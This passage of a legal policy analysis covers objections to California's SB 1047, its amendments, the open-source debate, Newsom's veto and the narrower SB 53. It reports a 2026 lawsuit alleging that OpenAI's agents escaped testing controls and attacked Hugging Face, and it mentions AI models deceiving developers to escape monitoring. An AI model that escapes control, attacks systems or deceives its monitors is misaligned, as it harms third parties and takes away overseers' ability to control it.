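For his second legal objection, Rinehart quoted Kevin Bankston, an expert in technology law, who said the bill's know-your-customer rule for cloud companies appeared to violate the Stored Communications Act. This 1986 federal law limits what providers of communications and computing services may tell the government about their customers. Rinehart explained that the government generally needs a subpoena or a court order to get such information, while the bill told companies to provide records when the state asked.

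The objection is plausible, but a small amendment could have resolved it. The Act restricts giving records to the government but does not stop a cloud company from collecting and keeping customers' identifying information, so legislators could have kept most of the rule and required a subpoena for government access to the records. The developers' duties did not depend on the rule.

### California's power over a national industry

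Opponents of state AI laws also rely on the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts have inferred from this that states may not unduly interfere with the national market, even when Congress has passed no law. Rinehart does not make this argument in either of his essays on the bill. He comes closest in his September remark that truly dangerous models are a federal matter.

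The venture capital firm a16z, which opposed SB 1047, published a discussion among three appellate lawyers called *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*. One of them, Paul Mezzina, said the doctrine bars states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses, as New Jersey did when it closed its landfills to other states' waste. SB 1047 did not discriminate in this way, because it treated developers from every state alike.

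Whether SB 1047 would have regulated conduct outside California is a harder question. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs raised in conditions the state considered inhumane, although the law affected farms across the country. Mezzina thought the result might have been different if California had outlawed the way farmers in Iowa raised their pigs. SB 1047 resembled that hypothetical law in that its duties applied to training as well as release. A company that trained its models in Texas could have argued that California was regulating conduct outside its borders, and its case would have been much stronger than that of a company in San Francisco. Another of the lawyers, Allon Kedem, noted that courts can avoid the problem by reading a broadly worded law to cover only conduct within the state.

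Courts may also strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Iowa lost such a case after it banned 65-foot trailers that neighbouring states allowed, because the judges did not believe the longer trailers were more dangerous than shorter ones. Rinehart's complaint that the threat from advanced AI was "highly contested" would have helped a challenger to SB 1047. However, some Supreme Court justices think judges should not weigh burdens against benefits in these cases, and online businesses have often lost similar challenges. *State Regulation of Online Behavior* (2023) cites appeals court decisions that upheld California's captioning rules for CNN's online videos, Kentucky's price-gouging law for sales on Amazon, and a Connecticut law on gift cards sold online.

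The argument for federal regulation is easier to defend as policy. In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, the law professor Kevin Frazier recalled that Thomas Jefferson had lamented how little power Congress had to deal with national emergencies before the Constitution. An AI catastrophe would also extend beyond California. But Congress can override state laws when it wants to, and Farlow recounts in *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* that the Senate voted 99–1 in 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on most state AI laws.

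President Trump then tried to limit state laws through the courts. In his December 2025 order, he told the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge these laws, including on dormant Commerce Clause grounds, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review criticizes this strategy for treating state laws as suspect simply because they differ. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI*, reported that a comprehensive federal AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic was still before Congress in November 2026.

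### Liability without SB 1047

California has meanwhile used its existing laws. On 16 November 2026 its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack by the company's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings claims under two broad laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The public nuisance statute lets officials act against activities that endanger the community.

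The complaint alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days. It says OpenAI had assured the public that it tested models under strict control, while it deliberately left out safeguards during experiments and missed signs that agents had escaped. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Barmann, OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory had identified.

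Other plaintiffs have made similar claims. A public interest law group sued OpenAI over the same attack, arguing that the company "straightforwardly violated California law", according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Florida had sued in June over ChatGPT's alleged risks to the public. Its claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

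These suits partly support the view that states can pursue AI developers without a special law, although the courts may still reject the claims. They also weaken Rinehart's complaint about vagueness, because "unfair" and "nuisance" are no clearer than "reasonable care". The veto left developers with uncertain liability and no statute listing their main duties.

Existing law did little to help California find out what went wrong. The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with a small amount of mostly public information. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and prompt reports of safety incidents that increased the risk of critical harm. The attack probably fell short of critical harm, since the complaint's opening account mentions no mass casualties or damage near $500 million.

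## The amendments, open-source developers and the veto

By the time SB 1047 reached Governor Newsom, legislators had changed or removed much of what Rinehart had criticized in May. In September, Rinehart judged that the changes had made little difference. He was mostly right about the work the bill would have required of developers, but not about the penalties for failing to do it.

### How the bill changed

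Most of the changes relevant to Rinehart's objections came in three of the bill's ten amended versions, which LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates to 5 June, 20 June and 19 August. Wiener offered the first set of changes after complaints from industry. The second followed a hearing on 18 June before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and Wiener proposed the third on 15 August.

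The table compares the text Rinehart read in early May with the final bill. His May essay does not mention the penalty of perjury or the uniform price lists.

| Provision in early May | What legislators did | What the final bill kept |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of any model expected to match a 10^26-operation model from 2024 | Replaced it with a $100 million cost floor (5 June) | A computing threshold that officials could reset from 2027 |
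| Limited duty exemption | Eased the test (5 June), then abolished the exemption (20 June) | Duties for every covered model |
| Frontier Model Division | Abolished it (August) | Three of its main powers, now with the Government Operations Agency |
| "Reasonable assurance" of safety | Changed it to "reasonable care" (August) | A standard for courts to interpret |
| Yearly certificate under penalty of perjury | Replaced it with a signed statement of compliance (August) | Existing penalties for false filings |
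| Fines for any violation | Limited developers' fines mainly to violations that cause harm or an imminent threat (August) | Ceilings of 10% and 30%, now of computing cost alone |
| Court-ordered deletion of a model | Cut the explicit mention (August) | Injunctions and any other relief a court thought appropriate |
| Uniform public price lists | Cut them (August) | Nothing |
| Know-your-customer rule | Replaced yearly checks with checks before each repeat use (by August) | Records for the state on request, with no subpoena |
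| Full shutdown of all copies | Limited it to copies the developer controls (June to August) | The kill switch itself |

The June text, California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), made the exemption easier to get. Instead of having to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, developers had to give reasonable assurance that the model lacked one, which under the new text did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported that some supporters of regulation disliked the other main change, the cost floor, because they thought it would weaken the law over time.

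Two weeks later the Assembly committee abolished the exemption. The California Chamber of Commerce had called the exemption a "catch-22", because a developer had to judge a model before training it but could not test the model until afterwards. The Chamber concluded that the bill would stop companies from training frontier models. That was an exaggeration, since a developer without an exemption could still train a model if it met the full list of duties, and could then test the model and claim the exemption. The committee agreed that the timing was confusing, but it also reasoned that a bill based on the danger of very large models should not excuse some of them entirely.

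The committee also required outside audits starting in 2028, and the final bill moved the start up to 2026. Some amendments therefore added to the work Rinehart had complained about.

The August package contained most of the concessions. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation sponsored the bill, summarised it for the public in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. According to Calvin, the Government Operations Agency took over the Frontier Model Division's three most important jobs: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. The Board of Frontier Models, which would oversee this work, grew from five members to nine. Developers no longer had to list their specific tests before training, because testing often changes as a model develops, but they had to record them before release.

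### Rinehart's September verdict

Rinehart acknowledged four of these changes, noting that legislators had removed the benchmark clause, added the cost floor, given the Government Operations Agency a say in which models the bill covered, and dropped the price lists. But he wrote that the requirements for covered models had not "substantially changed" and listed five of them: cybersecurity, a kill switch, a safety and security protocol, a yearly review of that protocol, and reasonable care to take other appropriate measures.

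All five correspond to items on the list he gave in May, so he had good grounds for saying that the core survived. But that list had seven items. One of the missing two is the duty to "implement all covered guidance", which the final text reduced to a duty to "consider" guidance and industry best practices. The other is the ban on starting to train a model that posed an unreasonable risk. That ban was the part of the bill most vulnerable to his First Amendment argument, and he did not mention its removal.

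He also did not discuss the penalties, which he had called "remarkably steep" in May. The May text allowed such fines even for paperwork failures. Under the final text, a developer would have owed them only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage, theft, or an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could still have asked a court to order the developer to comply. Cloud companies and auditors could still have owed fines without any harm, but the maximum for a cloud company's first violation would have been $50,000.

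Rinehart still listed "certification" among the duties in September. By then, the chief technology officer or a more senior officer only had to sign a yearly statement of compliance, and no longer under penalty of perjury. This lowered the officer's personal legal risk, but the paperwork would have been much the same, since the statement had to assess the model's risks and explain how the officer had checked compliance.

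Rinehart also misdescribed the Government Operations Agency's new power when he wrote that it could designate any model that cost $100 million as covered. The agency would have set a general computing threshold by regulation, with the Board's approval, and could not have picked out individual models. But he was right about how far the power could reach, because a low enough threshold would have brought every model above the cost floor under the bill. Under the June version, officials would have had to target models that posed the "greatest risk" of enabling critical harms. The final version changed this to "significant risk", which gave them more discretion.

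### Open-source developers

In his August essay, Rinehart reported that the people he had met from the AI safety movement disagreed about open models. Some thought open models increased existential risk, while others, like Rinehart, thought they could help reduce it. He also noted that open source had an unusual mix of supporters in Washington, including Senator J.D. Vance and Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan, who valued it for promoting competition. Other critics related the issue to SB 1047.

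Open-source developers worried that the law could make publishing a model's weights too risky, because it might hold them responsible for every copy. Once weights are published, anyone can copy them and train the safeguards away, and the developer cannot recall the copies or switch them off.

The spring version of the bill gave open-source developers reason to worry. It defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and all its copies on every computer in the control of "a person", without specifying which person. Any modified copy could count as a derivative model, no matter how much someone else had retrained it. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that developers might be liable for uses they could not foresee or block, and that the user who meant to do harm should be liable instead.

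Legislators largely solved the shutdown problem. The June amendments excluded derivatives outside the developer's control, and the Assembly committee explained that a company could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model. It told the open-source community that "the models they download will not contain an immutable kill switch". The June definition still listed "a covered model" without saying who controlled it, but the final text specified this. The bill still required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, even if those customers were only running one. A cloud company could therefore have stopped some copies of an open model that its developer could not.

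Responsibility for modified models was harder to settle. Legislators first made anyone who fine-tuned a model responsible for the result if they used more than 25% of the computing power used to train the original. They then changed the threshold to 3 × 10^25 operations, and in August they added the $10 million cost threshold. Calvin stressed that anyone who spent less than $10 million would have no obligations under the bill, and that no agency could lower this amount. But at the 2023 price of about $100 million for 10^26 operations, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $30 million. The $10 million threshold would have mattered only if computing became much cheaper or officials lowered the operations threshold.

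These thresholds protected people who modified models but did much less for the original developer, who remained responsible until somebody else crossed them. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much retraining. It cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which it put at roughly 200,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. According to leaked figures that the committee treated with caution, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. A user might therefore remove a model's safeguards at almost no cost, long before responsibility passed to that user. The committee responded by letting officials adjust the thresholds from 2027.

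The August package also limited liability to harms that a model "caused or materially enabled". Calvin gave the example of an attacker who modifies a safe model to make it dangerous. If the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the original developer would not be liable. That would protect developers whose models add little to what attackers can already do, but it would help much less with a model that cost over $100 million to train, because few attackers could afford to build their own.

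Supporters and news reports sometimes made the final bill sound narrower than it was. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that the state could hold developers liable for harm from models "they directly control". That limit applied to the shutdown and cybersecurity duties, but the California Legislature's final text did not apply it to the duty to take reasonable care that derivatives did not pose unreasonable risks, or to the ban on releasing a model that posed such a risk. The definition of a derivative excluded most cheaply fine-tuned copies, but the developer still had to test how later modifications could make the original model dangerous.

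The bill would not have banned open models. If a developer tested its own model by trying to retrain it for harmful purposes and found nothing dangerous, it would have had good evidence of reasonable care. But if the tests revealed a serious danger, the developer might have had to keep the weights private, since it could not impose safeguards on other people's copies. Supporters considered this the purpose of the bill, while opponents thought it punished developers for other people's crimes, so no amendment could have satisfied both.

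### Newsom's reasons

Newsom had said little publicly about whether he would sign the bill, and Rinehart reported in September that both sides were flooding the governor's office with letters. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons for rejecting it. He thought a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He objected that the bill ignored whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

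Rinehart agreed with the last point. In September he complained that experts had not agreed on the safety protocols the bill required, and that its premise that advanced models are dangerous was still in dispute. Both men worried about harm to innovation and viewed the work of the federal AI Safety Institute favourably.

Rinehart had feared in May that the bill would cover too many small models, while Newsom complained that it did not cover small models at all. Rinehart wanted legislators to wait until harms were clearly established, and he thought the federal government should handle truly dangerous models. Newsom wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He did not mention the First Amendment, the Stored Communications Act or the meaning of reasonable care, which Rinehart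 had focused on most.

Nothing in Newsom's veto message suggests that Rinehart's arguments influenced the decision, though Newsom may have had legal doubts he didn't mention. Rinehart's work did reach the campaign against the bill. On its page for lawmakers, the Chamber of Progress repeated his view that the bill was "probably illegal".

Some supporters of the bill did not believe Newsom's explanation. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, pointed out that the governor had warned of the bill's "chilling effect" and worried about small companies before complaining that it left small models alone. He thought Newsom would have been even less likely to sign a broader bill. He suggested that the real reason was concern for the industry, lobbying or Newsom's presidential ambitions, but he had no direct evidence. Senator Wiener said in a statement from his office that the veto left companies with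 "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers" and that the industry's voluntary commitments could not be enforced.

Mowshowitz took Newsom's argument about high-risk uses more seriously, though he thought it was wrong. He argued that a general-purpose model can serve almost any use and that a government cannot control what people do with published weights. He also expected rules for particular uses to burden far more businesses than SB 1047 would have. Dean Ball, whose criticism of the bill Rinehart had endorsed in May, shared that fear. Ball gave the example of companies seeking California government contracts, which already had to document their every use of generative AI. Anyone who opposed SB 1047 because of its compliance costs, as Rinehart did, had reason to worry about the use-based rules Newsom seemed to prefer.

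### The narrower law of 2025

Newsom did not follow that path for the largest models. After the veto he convened a group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, to carry out the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which analyzed the bill as amended on 5 September, called it "much narrower than its predecessor".

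SB 53 does not require a kill switch or know-your-customer checks. It imposes no general duty of reasonable care and does not forbid releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Legislators also removed a proposed requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Large developers must still write, publish and follow a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework, but they choose its standards themselves. The maximum fine is $1 million, while under SB 1047 the maximum for a first violation that caused harm would have been at least $10 million.

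The new law, SB 53, is also more precise. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. SB 1047 did not specify how many deaths counted as mass casualties. Officials cannot change which developers SB 53 covers, but the Department of Technology can recommend changes to the Legislature each year.

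SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, even though Newsom had objected to regulation by model size. It replaced the $100 million training-cost threshold with a test of company size, so the full duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This supports Mowshowitz's suspicion that a broader bill would not have won Newsom over. But it is also consistent with Newsom's complaint about "stringent standards", because SB 53's duties are much lighter.

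The main change for open-source developers is that SB 53 requires them to disclose risks but not to prevent harm from other people's versions of their models. Publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it, so the developer must issue a transparency report, and a large developer must include a summary of its risk assessments.

The reporting rules are also weaker. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, unless it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably not have qualified on that ground. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, but only if the deception clearly increases the risk of catastrophe.

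Anthropic supported SB 53, while the Chamber of Progress opposed it, as it had SB 1047. The law leaves out most of what Rinehart criticised in the earlier bill, including the vague standard of care. It still requires companies to publish safety plans, a requirement they could still challenge as compelled speech.
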